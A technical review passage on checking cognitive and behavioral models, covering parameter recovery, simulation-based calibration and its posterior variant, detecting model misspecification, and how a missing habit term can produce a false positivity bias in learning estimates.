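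A check of the full procedure would simulate each participant once and then retrain the reward, the policies and the router from the simulated actions alone. This would take a lot of computation but would be feasible, since the researchers had already trained the model three times for every participant in the crossing game, and the full check would take about as long as one more round of training. To test whether the reward was recovered, they would also have to remove shaping before comparing the old and new rewards.

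### Estimating rewards and rationality together in games

In small environments, researchers can recover rewards and rationality together without repeatedly solving a planning problem. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study zero-sum games in which both players follow the softmax rule. They represent rationality with a temperature τ = 1/β. Each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, so the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the weighted sum of the expected feature differences, divided by τ.

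Least squares can estimate the weights divided by the temperature τ, but it cannot separate the two. Virk and colleagues separate them by requiring the list of weights to have length 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. If least squares returns (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the temperature must be 2 and the weights (0.6, 0.8).

The test used simulated games with 10 actions per player, five features, random weights and a true temperature of 2. Each of the 50 repetitions had 10,000 observed rounds. The table compares the average error in the weights with the error that a wrong scale alone would cause.

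| Temperature used | Error due to scale alone | Average error in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 |

Assuming a temperature of 1 halves all the weights and assuming 4 doubles them, which accounts for nearly all of the error in the last two rows. The method did slightly better with an estimated temperature than with the correct one because it also used the fact that the true weight vector has length 1. Nobody knows this length for a real player. If the assumed length is wrong, the weights still have the right proportions, but the estimated temperature is off by the same factor.

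Virk and colleagues extend the method to sequential games and test it on one with eight states. They estimate each player's choice probabilities in every state from simple frequencies, use these to find the value of each action, and subtract the discounted value of the next state to obtain the reward. They never have to work out an optimal plan. They also assume that action values are weighted sums of known features, which rules out shaping as long as no combination of the features adds the same amount to every action in a state. The errors shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, even when they had to estimate where actions lead.

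The frequencies are reliable only because each of the eight states occurs often. They could not be estimated reliably in the crossing game, where most situations occur once. The generating weights were random numbers, so the simulations test the mathematics and the software but do not show how well the method would work for rewards like those of real players.

### Estimating attention when the reward is known

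Some researchers assume that they know the reward and estimate how a person plans. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who overlook things. At the start of a trip, the driver selects a set of objects to keep in mind and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of selecting a set C is proportional to

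exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias)

The bias term makes a driver more or less likely to notice certain kinds of objects. Banerjee and colleagues tested recovery in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers, drew each driver's three biases uniformly between −50 and 50, and generated 125 trips per driver. They recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but recovered the bias for parked cars less well.

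The difference follows from the model's reward values. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car. If a driver who overlooked the car would certainly hit it, the log odds of noticing it would be 100 − 1 plus the bias. Even with a bias of −50 this is 49, so the driver practically always notices the car. A driver with a bias of 50 behaves the same way, so no number of trips would be enough to tell the two apart. Hitting a cone loses the driver only 10 points, so a strong bias can outweigh the benefit of noticing it.

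A second simulation used ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Solving a new planning problem for every set of objects would have taken too long, so Banerjee and colleagues used a single driving policy from an earlier project by two of them and removed from its input the vehicles that the simulated driver had overlooked. They simulated 215 drivers with 80 trips each, about 12 minutes of driving in total per driver, and recovered the biases reliably. With less data, the estimates did not stabilize.

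The shortcut that made this check practical also makes it easier to pass, because the same policy generated the trips and was used to interpret them. The check therefore assumes that the researcher knows exactly how a person drives once their attention is given. No human drivers took part, because the Waymo recordings contain the positions of vehicles but not the drivers' actions. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and attention together to future work.

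### Choosing an environment that reveals the parameters

A driver's bias about parked cars would be easier to detect on roads where overlooking a car usually does little harm. More generally, researchers can look for environments where people with different parameters behave differently. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for a planning game called Mouselab. The player sees a branching tree of hidden rewards, can reveal any of them for 1 point each, and then picks a path from the root to the end of a branch. The model's parameters are a planning horizon of one, two or three levels and a working memory that holds the last two or the last five revealed rewards.

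For each candidate tree, Dubey and colleagues simulate players with known parameters and compute the posterior, which is the probability of each parameter value given the player's behavior. They then calculate the *expected information gain*:

gain = average of ln(posterior probability of the true value / prior probability of the true value)

The gain is zero when behavior provides no information about the horizon. With three equally likely horizons, the maximum gain is ln 3 = 1.10, which occurs when the true horizon can always be identified from behavior. The table gives the results for the planning horizon when memory is fixed at two. Accuracy is the share of simulated datasets for which the most probable horizon was the true one. The two accuracy columns come from separate simulations.

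| Levels in the tree | Expected information gain | Accuracy, same simulation | Accuracy, separate simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 65% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 72% | 67% |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most informative tree does not necessarily have the best recovery, since six levels give the highest gain but five levels give 100% accuracy in the last column. The evidence for this is weak. Every figure in the last column is a multiple of one third, which suggests that the separate simulation had only one dataset for each horizon. In the simulation that produced the gains, accuracy and gain rise together from the first row to the last.

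A similar problem affects Dubey and colleagues' results for horizon and memory together. The two-level tree provides no information about either parameter, so all six combinations remain equally probable, and overall accuracy is 17%, or one in six. Accuracy was perfect for players with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory, which Dubey and colleagues suggest shows that small trees are enough to identify simple strategies. The same pattern would occur if the software broke every tie by reporting the first combination on its list, which would always be right for one type of player and always wrong for the other five.

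Larger trees also require more effort from participants. For four of the six combinations, the three-level tree gave the most information per click, so an experimenter with little time might prefer several small trees to one large one. When the researchers calculated which tree was best for both parameters, the answer was the largest candidate, with five levels, so they could have found it by simply picking the largest. An automated search is likely to be more useful when the differences between candidates are harder to judge by eye.

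Computing exact posteriors for thousands of simulated players is slow, so Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate the results. The network ranked the trees correctly by informativeness but was much worse at estimating the parameters of individual players. With the five-level tree, it identified the right combination of horizon and memory for 46% of the simulated datasets, compared with 88% for the exact calculation.

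## Checking the whole posterior distribution

Dubey and colleagues' exact calculation gave a probability for each combination of horizon and memory, not just a best guess. Many Bayesian analyses also report uncertainty, either as an interval or as a probability, such as a 97% chance that a person is loss-averse. A recovery plot of point estimates can look excellent even when the software makes every interval half as wide as it should be.

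### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher believes about a parameter before seeing the data. The earlier group prior for the 20-choice task gives a 95% chance that β is between 0.4 and 2.4. The researcher then multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every β and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The result is the *posterior*, which describes what the researcher should believe after seeing the data. If the person picks the better option in 18 of the 20 choices, the posterior gives a 95% chance that β is between about 1.0 and 2.5.

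For most models nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so software produces random draws that should follow it. The draws can be wrong because of a coding mistake, or because the algorithm rarely reaches some plausible values.

One simulated dataset is not enough to show whether a program computes the correct posterior. Suppose again that true values and estimation errors both have a variance of 1, and let the group mean be 0. The correct posterior is then centered on half the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, consider a generating value of 0 that produces an estimate of 2.1. The correct posterior is centered on 1.05, and its 80% interval misses the generating value. A program that mistakenly set both variances to 10 would give the same center with a standard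 deviation of 2.24. Its interval would include 0, so the faulty program would look better than the correct one on this dataset.

### Ranking the generating value

To get around this, Talts and colleagues check many datasets together. Their method, *simulation-based calibration* (SBC), has five steps.

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Fit the model to the dataset and take L draws from the posterior.
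4. Count the draws that are below the generating value. This count is the *rank*, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Here are three runs of the example above, with L = 3.

| Generating value | Estimate from simulated choices | Center of posterior | Posterior draws | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.1, 0.5, 1.3 | 2 |
| −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8, −0.3, 0.4 | 0 |
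| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2, −0.5, 0.1 | 3 |

If the software is correct, all the ranks are equally likely. The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For a parameter value θ,

prior(θ) × P(data | θ) = P(data) × posterior(θ | data)

The left side describes the simulation, which draws θ and then the data. The right side describes the reverse order, drawing the data first and then θ from the posterior given those data. Both orders produce each pair of θ and data equally often. Given the data, the generating value is therefore one more draw from the posterior, independent of the L draws that the software produced. Among L + 1 independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest and so on. Every rank has probability 1/(L + 1), whatever the data, so the histogram should be flat.

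Errors in the posterior change the shape of the histogram. In the example with three draws, the probability of each rank would be:

| Software's posterior | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct width (overconfident) | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct width (underconfident) | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Too high by one standard deviation (biased) | 55% | 25% | 13% | 7% |

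When the posterior is too narrow, the generating value often falls outside the range of the draws, so ranks pile up at both ends and the histogram is U-shaped. When the posterior is too wide, the draws tend to surround the generating value, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. When the posterior is too high, most draws are above the generating value, so low ranks are common.

Small errors take many simulated datasets to detect. With 80 datasets, each of the four bars should contain about 20, but chance alone can put a bar anywhere from 13 to 27. The overconfident posterior in the table would produce bars of about 28, 12, 12 and 28, which are barely outside that range. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 datasets in most of their examples, though they note that even a few can expose a gross error.

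Many algorithms also produce each draw by modifying the previous one, so neighboring draws are similar. This clustering makes the ranks pile up at the ends, as if the posterior were too narrow. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only draws spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, such as every tenth one.

SBC can find mistakes too subtle for a recovery plot. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) used SBC to test three ways of programming a model whose parameters are four proportions in increasing order. One version had an exponent off by one. Its estimates were only slightly biased, and Modrák and colleagues think an informal check would probably have missed the error, but SBC detected it from the ranks.

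### Errors that cancel

A flat histogram does not guarantee a correct posterior. Software that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes SBC and also achieves perfect coverage. When the data indicate a high value, the generating value tends to rank too high among these draws, and when they indicate a low value, it tends to rank too low. These errors cancel exactly over all datasets.

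Modrák and colleagues solve this problem by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood of the simulated data. If the software is correct, the generating value has a higher likelihood than a posterior draw half the time. If the software returns the prior, this happens 70% of the time in the example above, because the data came from the generating value. In their own simulations, a handful of datasets was enough to show the problem.

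Checking the likelihood also helps when parameters trade off, as the learning rate and β do. Software may get the range of each parameter right but treat their errors as uncorrelated, and the ranks for each parameter will still be flat. If the true correlation is −0.8 and both parameters are in standardized units, this mistake makes the uncertainty about their sum 2.2 times as large as it should be. Modrák and colleagues tested an error of this kind, and the likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem.

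### Starting from the real data

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests the software on simulated participants whose parameters are drawn from the prior, including some unlike any real participant. If the software fails only for a rare kind of person, the few bad runs may go unnoticed among hundreds of good ones. If it fails only for parameter values that no real person would have, the researcher may waste time fixing a problem that doesn't affect the study.

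Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the check on parameter values that are plausible given the real data. They fit the model to these data and draw a parameter value from the posterior. They then simulate a new dataset from that value, fit the model to the real and simulated data together, and rank the value among draws from the new posterior. This is close to the common practice of simulating from a fitted model, but drawing from the whole posterior also covers values besides the best-fitting one that fit the choices well.

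The refit has to include the real data because they helped determine the generating values. Suppose a participant's estimate in the earlier example is 1. The posterior is centered on 0.5, so the generating values and the simulated estimates also average 0.5. If the researcher refits the model to the simulated data alone, the original prior pulls the new posterior halfway back to the group mean, so its center averages 0.25. The generating values then rank too high even though every calculation is correct. Including the real data makes the first posterior the prior for the second fit. The new center then averages 0.5, and the proof that all ranks are equally likely applies again.

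In the first of three case studies, Säilynoja and colleagues tested the method on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, which they programmed in two mathematically equivalent ways. One version estimates each group's average directly, and the other estimates how far it is from the overall average, in units of the spread between groups. Ordinary SBC with 500 runs showed no problem with either. Posterior SBC showed that the direct version worked well for a dataset with large differences between groups and little noise, while the other version did not. For a dataset with small differences and a lot of noise, the direct version often overestimated the spread between groups. The software's warnings indicated the same problems, but not the direction or size of the errors.

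The second case study modeled hare and lynx populations, using records of pelts collected between 1900 and 1920. Ordinary SBC indicated a problem, but posterior SBC did not. The prior allowed combinations of birth and death rates that produced unrealistic populations and were hard to fit. Avoiding these combinations also made posterior SBC faster. Its 500 runs took 2.5 hours, while 250 runs of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours.

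The third example is the closest to the models in this report. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted two drift diffusion models to choices, response times and brain recordings from two real datasets. They used a neural network trained on simulated data, which produced the posteriors almost instantly. The network recovered most parameters well from simulated datasets, and ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both models. Posterior SBC showed minor problems with the first model on one dataset. The second model's posterior for average visual processing time was badly wrong on both datasets. Neural networks can fail when real data differ from their training data, so good results on simulations from the prior are weak evidence that the network will work for real participants.

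Passing posterior SBC does not prove that the original posterior is right. The refit uses about twice as much data, and an algorithm may handle the new posterior better or worse than the original. If this is a concern, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data for the first fit. Software that ignores all data would also pass this version unless the researcher ranks the likelihood too.

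### Widening a posterior that is too narrow

Fast approximate methods often produce posteriors that are too narrow, and an exact method may be too slow to replace them. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, propose using the SBC runs to correct the width. For each simulated dataset, they compute

z = (generating value − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation

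If the posteriors are correct, z has a standard deviation of 1 across datasets. If its standard deviation is 3, the generating values are typically three times as far from the posterior mean as they should be, so the researcher widens the posterior for the real data by a factor of 3.

Cai and colleagues first tested this on a posterior they had deliberately made three times too narrow, and obtained a widening factor of 3.08. They then used a fast approximation to estimate the average effect across eight schools in a standard teaching example, and obtained 2.48. Comparison with a more accurate method showed that a factor of about 2 would have been enough to correct the width. The extra widening made up for the approximate posteriors also being off-center, by different amounts for different datasets. The corrected intervals contain the generating value about as often as they should, but they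 are wider than intervals from the correct posterior.

The method applies the same correction factor to all datasets, so it can be right on average but wrong for the dataset of interest. It also corrects each parameter separately, so it does not correct errors in the correlations between parameters.

Computing the correction from values that fit the real data can make a correct posterior both biased and overconfident. For the participant with an estimate of 1, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Cai and colleagues show that drawing generating values from this posterior, refitting without the real data and correcting both center and width would change the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.61. They expect the problem to be much smaller in hierarchical models with many groups, because posterior draws for all the groups together look much like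 draws from the prior.

### Calibration and precision

A posterior is *calibrated* if its probabilities are right on average, so that 80% intervals contain the generating value 80% of the time. It is *precise* if it is narrow. A calibrated posterior can be very imprecise. If the error variance in the example were 9 instead of 1, the correct posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 1 for the prior. The ranks would be uniform, but the researcher would have learned almost nothing about the person.

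The same is true of parameters that no amount of data could separate, such as β and the value difference in the 20-choice task. A correct posterior spreads its probability along the whole ridge according to the prior, and passes SBC. Helzner found a less extreme case in the study of choices under uncertainty. With 999 simulated datasets, the ranks for β, beliefs and utilities were all consistent with a flat histogram, even though the posteriors for beliefs and utilities were wide and correlated. Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the well-calibrated method with the narrowest posteriors.

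Conversely, a point estimate can be systematically too high or too low even when the inference is correct. A person whose true value is 2 will get a posterior mean of 1 on average, which looks like a serious bias in a recovery plot. But the people who get a posterior mean of 1 have true values that average 1, because values near the group mean are more common than extreme ones. This is why Helzner's intervals for β could be well calibrated even though the estimates were too low for the largest values.

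### What SBC costs

SBC needs a full set of posterior draws for each simulated dataset, while ordinary recovery often needs only the best-fitting parameters. Modrák and colleagues estimate that checking whether an algorithm has worked takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws per dataset. The fits can run in parallel, and Talts and colleagues needed at most a few hours on computing clusters for each of their examples. But hundreds of refits may be impractical for a slow model like Kim and colleagues'. A trained neural network, by contrast, can complete hundreds of refits in seconds.

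The computation SBC requires is hard to justify for a study that reports only point estimates and uses them to rank people. It makes more sense when the conclusions depend on intervals or probabilities, or when the software is new. A researcher who runs SBC can also make a recovery plot with almost no extra work by saving the posterior mean from each fit along with the rank statistic.

Neither version of SBC can show that the model is wrong. Ordinary SBC doesn't use the real data. Posterior SBC does, but the proof that all ranks are equally likely holds for any real data, including choices a person made by tossing a coin or following a habit the model leaves out. Posterior predictive checks can show that the model is wrong, but according to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a failed check may also be due to inaccurate inference.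 A failure is therefore easier to interpret if the software has already passed SBC.

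## Why successful recovery does not show that the model is right

Ordinary recovery checks share this limit with SBC. For a given task and estimator, a person's real choices can affect the check only through the parameter values that the researcher simulates from.

### Two people with the same estimates

Let y be a person's choices, x the task they faced, and T the fitting method, which turns choices into estimates. A recovery check that starts from fitted values has three steps.

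1. Fit the real choices: θ̂ = T(y, x)
2. Simulate new choices y* from P(y* | θ̂, x)
3. Refit the model: θ̂* = T(y*, x)

The researcher then compares θ̂* with θ̂. The real choices y appear only in step 1. If two people face the same task and their choices yield the same estimates, steps 2 and 3 are the same for both, and the computer will produce identical results if it uses the same random numbers. This holds even if one person follows the model exactly and the other chooses in some entirely different way.

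The argument also applies to generating values from other sources. If the researcher draws them from the posterior, two people with the same posterior get the same result. If the values come from a grid or from a prior chosen in advance, the check doesn't use the real choices, so the researcher can run it before anyone takes part.

Simulating data from the model guarantees that a true parameter value exists. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) gives the existence of such a value as the common definition of a well-specified model. A real person may have no such value. Wilson and Collins therefore call even successful recovery "a best-case scenario". They think real behavior is unlikely ever to match it, because the mind is probably much more complex than any model of it.

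### A wrong model still has a best fit

A wrong model often produces stable, plausible estimates. Rawat and Rust describe estimation as a search for the reward function whose implied behavior "best approximates observed behavior". That search can find a best approximation even if no reward function gives a good one. Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, likewise note that estimates can be optimal by a given criterion when the model is misspecified.

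As the number of trials grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate of β normally settles on the value that maximizes

average of ln P(choice | β)

where the average is over the person's actual behavior. If the model is right, this is the true β. If the model is wrong, it is the β that makes the person's behavior as probable as the model allows. The mathematics is old, and *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* lists a 1967 paper by Huber among the foundational work. A recovery check takes this best-fitting value as the truth and can return it very precisely.

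### A person who guesses

Suppose a person takes the better option on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the person picks the better option 80% of the time, whatever the stakes.

Suppose a person picks the better of two options 80% of the time, however much the options differ in value. If the options always differ by 1, the softmax rule fits this person perfectly at β = 1.39, and no number of choices from that task could distinguish the person from a softmax chooser. But when the difference is 3, the fitted model predicts that the person will pick the better option 98% of the time, while the person will still do so only 80% of the time.

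Now suppose the task has equal numbers of trials at differences of 1 and 3. The log-likelihood peaks where the gaps between observed and predicted shares, weighted by the value difference, add up to zero. This happens at about β = 0.585:

1 × (0.80 − 0.642) + 3 × (0.80 − 0.853) ≈ 0

| Value difference | Person | Softmax fitted to difference 1 only (β = 1.39) | Softmax fitted to both (β = 0.585) |
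|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% | 85% |

The second fit is wrong at both differences. Yet if the researcher simulates 100 trials at each difference with β = 0.585 and refits the model, the estimates average 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With 10,000 trials at each difference, the standard deviation falls to 0.009. Repeating the experiment with the real person would not reveal the error either, because those estimates would also center on 0.585, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

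A recovery plot can look excellent even when nobody in the group follows the softmax rule. For example, if seven people guess on 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of trials, their best-fitting βs run from 1.02 down to 0.16. Simulating many datasets from each of these βs, with 100 trials at each difference, gives a recovery correlation of about 0.95.

The estimates still rank the seven people correctly by how often they guess, which may be enough for a study of attention. But they would mislead a researcher studying what happens when the stakes rise. At a difference of 10, β = 0.585 implies that the first person will pick the better option 99.7% of the time, when the true figure is still 80%.

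A milder form of this problem occurs in vision research. In a detection task, people sometimes blink or lose concentration and give a wrong answer, no matter how visible the target is. Wichmann and Hill show in *The psychometric function I* that fitting a model without such lapses can bias the estimate of how quickly performance improves with visibility, and that more trials do not remove the bias.

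### Does recovery support a model's psychological assumptions?

Some researchers go further and treat successful recovery as evidence that a model's assumptions are right. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* models how people learn about travel times, using participants who chose 20 times between a route that always took 5 minutes and one that took either 2 or 7. According to its appendix, successful recovery is evidence that, among other things, the model is identifiable, the software is correct, and "the cognitive assumptions hold when applied to real data".

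Recovery can support the first two conclusions, but the last does not follow from it. The researchers simulated 100 datasets with the same 83 people, tasks and number of trials as in the experiment. They drew the generating values from distributions they had chosen, such as learning rates spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95. The participants' choices affected the simulations only in that the researchers had excluded people who always took the same route. The check would have given the same result if the remaining 83 had tossed a coin to choose their route on every trip.

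A more modest version of the claim is that an experiment of this size and design can yield usable estimates of the learning parameters if people learn as the model assumes. The check supports this for the model with two groups of travelers, where most recovery correlations were above 0.8. For the real data, the researchers preferred a model with three groups, but they did not report a recovery check for it.

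Elsewhere the paper says more carefully that the recovery study reduces the concern that the results are artifacts of estimation, and that such internal checks do not replace validation with an independent sample.

The paper's better evidence for learning comes from a comparison that uses the real choices. With three groups, the model with learning reached a log-likelihood of −803.5, compared with −848.0 for a model with fixed preferences, and it still scored better after a penalty for its 12 extra parameters. This favors learning over fixed preferences but does not rule out explanations that neither model includes, such as habit, which the paper leaves to future work.

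### Estimates at a limit and failed recovery

Sometimes an estimate does suggest that the model is wrong. Wilson and Collins write that estimates at the edge of the permitted range are "often, but not always, a red flag". They add that a nonsensical value, such as a negative learning rate, may mean that the model lacks something important.

Wichmann and Hill recommend adding a lapse rate, the share of wrong answers that remains however easy the task is, and limiting it to 6%. They think a higher rate usually means that the experiment went wrong. The guesser's lapse rate is 20%. If the researcher adds a lapse rate with this limit to the softmax rule, the estimate stops at 6%, and the model still predicts 67% and 86% instead of 80% in both cases. An estimate stuck at its limit is a warning that the researcher should re-examine the fit. Without the limit, the lapse rate would rise to 20% and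 the model would fit perfectly.

But fitting the plain softmax model produced no such warning, since 0.585 is an ordinary value for β. The warning can also be false, because a true softmax chooser who happens never to pick the worse option also gets an estimate at the upper limit. Any such warning comes from fitting the real choices, before the recovery check begins.

Failed recovery is even less informative about misspecification, because its usual causes, a bug or an uninformative experiment, can occur with a correct model. A wrong model can make recovery fail indirectly, by pushing the fitted values into a range where recovery is poor. For instance, if someone plays the slot machines by tossing a coin, the fitted β will usually be close to zero, where the learning rate is almost impossible to recover. But recovery would be equally poor for a real learner with the same low β.

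### Comparing real and simulated likelihoods

A recovery study can also detect misfit if the researcher records the maximum log-likelihood each time the model is refitted to a simulated dataset. These values show how well the model would fit if it were right. If the log-likelihood of the real choices is lower than nearly all of them, something is wrong with the model. This comparison takes almost no extra computation, and it can reveal misfit because it uses the real choices as well as the simulated ones.

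Simulating data from the fitted model also solves a problem that Wilson and Collins raise about likelihood as an absolute measure of fit. When people choose partly at random, even the correct model cannot predict every choice, and nobody knows in advance how good the best possible score would be. The log-likelihoods of the simulated datasets provide a benchmark for the real one. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) makes this comparison for models used to infer students' skills from their test answers.

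In *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models*, Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2016) compared how probable simulated and real data were under a model of where people look next in a picture. They measured log-likelihood in bits per fixation, where a drop of 1 bit means that the model gives a typical fixation half the probability. Data simulated from the model scored −12.11, and the real data used for fitting scored −12.08. Real data not used for fitting scored −12.67, so the model gave a typical new fixation about a third less probability than a typical simulated one. The close match between the simulated data and the fitting data is weak evidence for the model, because fitting adjusts the model to make the fitting data as probable as possible.

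Comparing total log-likelihoods fails completely for the guesser. The table gives the average log-likelihoods for 100 trials at each difference, with β = 0.585.

| Value difference | Real choices | Simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −56.0 | −65.2 |
| 3 | −51.0 | −41.8 |
| Total | −107.0 | −107.0 |

The totals agree because fitting β makes the predicted sum of the value differences on trials where the person picks the better option equal the observed sum. The softmax log-likelihood depends on the choices only through this sum. Tygert and Ward (2013) warn in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* that when no two trials have the same options, the maximum log-likelihood depends on the data only through the fitted probabilities, so it is a poor test of whether those probabilities are right.

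The separate rows show the misfit. At a difference of 1, the real choices have a higher likelihood than the model predicts, because the person makes fewer mistakes than predicted. At a difference of 3, their likelihood is lower than predicted. A researcher who looked only for unusually low likelihoods would miss the misfit at a difference of 1, which is the clearer of the two.

### Measuring the misfit

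A standard statistic called the *deviance* combines the two rows into one test. For trials grouped by value difference, it is

D = 2 × Σ observed count × ln(observed count / predicted count)

where the sum runs over better and worse choices at each difference. If the guesser picks the better option in exactly 80 of the 100 trials at each difference, D is 13.9. According to *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), the deviance of grouped data follows a chi-square distribution when the model is right. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of groups minus the number of parameters, here 2 − 1 = 1. A correct model would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 13.9 only about twice in 10,000 experiments. With 20 trials at each difference, however, D would be about 2.8, and the test would miss the problem.

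The chi-square distribution does not apply to D when every trial is unique, as in most learning tasks. Wichmann and Hill find it unreliable for small grouped datasets too, and recommend simulating from the fitted model to find out how large D gets by chance. They also point out that a high D does not show why the model fits badly. The shape of the curve may be wrong, or the person may have learned or grown tired during the experiment.

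Tygert and Ward sort the trials by a relevant variable instead of grouping them, add up the differences between observed and predicted choices in that order, and record the largest running total. For the guesser, sorting by value difference gives a running total of about 16 after the first 100 trials, where chance would typically produce 4 or 5.

The responses can be sorted by a variable that the model ignores. Tygert and Ward tested a deliberately bad model of 39 yes-or-no responses, which left out both variables that predict them. The deviance looked ordinary, since about 25% of simulated datasets had one at least as large. When they sorted the responses using the two omitted variables, only one simulated dataset in 4 million had a running total as large as the real one. Similarly, sorting the choices in an experiment by trial number could reveal that someone stopped paying attention halfway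 through.

*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) suggests checking, even before fitting, whether the real data fall within the range of data simulated from the prior, but warns that comparing summaries separately may miss subtler problems. For example, the guesser's 80% at a difference of 1 is ordinary for someone with β = 1.39, and 80% at a difference of 3 is ordinary for someone with β = 0.46, but the combination is unusual.

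In simulations with several regression models, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that misspecification is harder to detect when a model has many parameters to estimate. If the researcher gave the softmax model a separate β for each value difference, the model would fit the guesser perfectly, with β values of 1.39 and 0.46 and a deviance of zero. The fall in β would then be the only sign that the model was wrong.

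A wrong model can also have a high likelihood. Wilson and Collins simulated two kinds of learner in a task where the correct action depends on a picture. One learned separately about each picture, and the other ignored the pictures. The model of the first learner gave higher probability to the second learner's choices than to the first's, because the second's were less random. But when simulated with the values fitted to the second learner, the model did much better at the task than that learner had, which showed that it was the wrong model.

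Robinson and colleagues argue for a more demanding test, in which the researcher estimates parameters in one setting and uses them to predict behavior in another. For the guesser, the researcher could fit β to 100 trials at a difference of 1 and predict the choices at a difference of 3. The guesser makes about 20 mistakes in 100 trials at a difference of 3, but the model predicts only one or two with β = 1.39, and only six with β = 0.9, which is about two standard errors lower.

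## What a wrong model does to the estimates

A researcher who suspects that a model is wrong in a particular way can measure the effect on the estimates with a *mismatched fit*, simulating choices from one model and fitting another to them. The softmax fit to the guesser was a simple case, and it revealed errors that an ordinary recovery check misses.

### Learning from good news, or just repeating choices

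Many studies have found that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. To measure this *positivity bias*, researchers give the slot-machine model two learning rates, one for outcomes better than expected and one for outcomes worse than expected. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) examined whether a habit of repeating choices could produce the same estimates in people who learn equally from both kinds of outcome.

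Positivity bias is easy to confuse with a tendency to repeat choices, because it also makes people repeat them. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and a machine wins half the time. A player with equal learning rates will value this machine at 0 on average, while a player with a learning rate of 0.5 for wins and 0.2 for losses will value it at 0.43, because each win has more effect than each loss. An equally good machine that the player has never tried stays at 0. With β = 3, the second player has a 78% chance of choosing the familiar machine.

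Sugawara and Katahira model habit with a trace C for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction τ of the way toward 1, and the other trace moves the same fraction toward 0. The log odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 are

β × (V₁ − V₂) + φ × (C₁ − C₂)

where φ is the strength of the habit. Their simulations used τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5. If both options seem equally good and both traces start at zero, such a player repeats their first choice 65% of the time. After choosing the same option three times in a row, they choose it again 76% of the time.

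The simulated players chose between pairs of symbols that won or lost points. In one condition they saw only the result of their own choice, and in the other they also saw what the rejected option would have brought. For each type of player and condition, Sugawara and Katahira simulated 100 datasets. Leaving out a feature that the players had produced these false findings:

| Simulated players | Fitted model | False finding |
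|---|---|---|
| Learn equally from good and bad outcomes (both rates 0.5), with a habit | Two learning rates, no habit | Positivity bias |
| Learn more from good outcomes (0.5 and 0.2), no habit | One learning rate, habit | Tendency to repeat choices |
| Learn more from bad outcomes (0.2 and 0.5), no habit | One learning rate, habit | Tendency to avoid recent choices |

A hybrid model with two learning rates and a habit separated the two features in all these cases.

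The researchers then ran the experiment online with 143 people, who took part in both conditions. When participants saw only the result of their own choice, the model without habit showed a clear positivity bias. In the hybrid model the bias disappeared (p = 0.59). A hybrid in which only the last choice mattered reduced the bias, but it was still significant (p = 0.03).

When participants saw the results of both options, the estimates from the model without habit showed a *confirmation bias*. Participants seemed to learn more from results that supported their choice, meaning good results for the chosen option and bad results for the rejected one. This bias also disappeared in the full hybrid (p = 0.36) but not in the version limited to the last choice.

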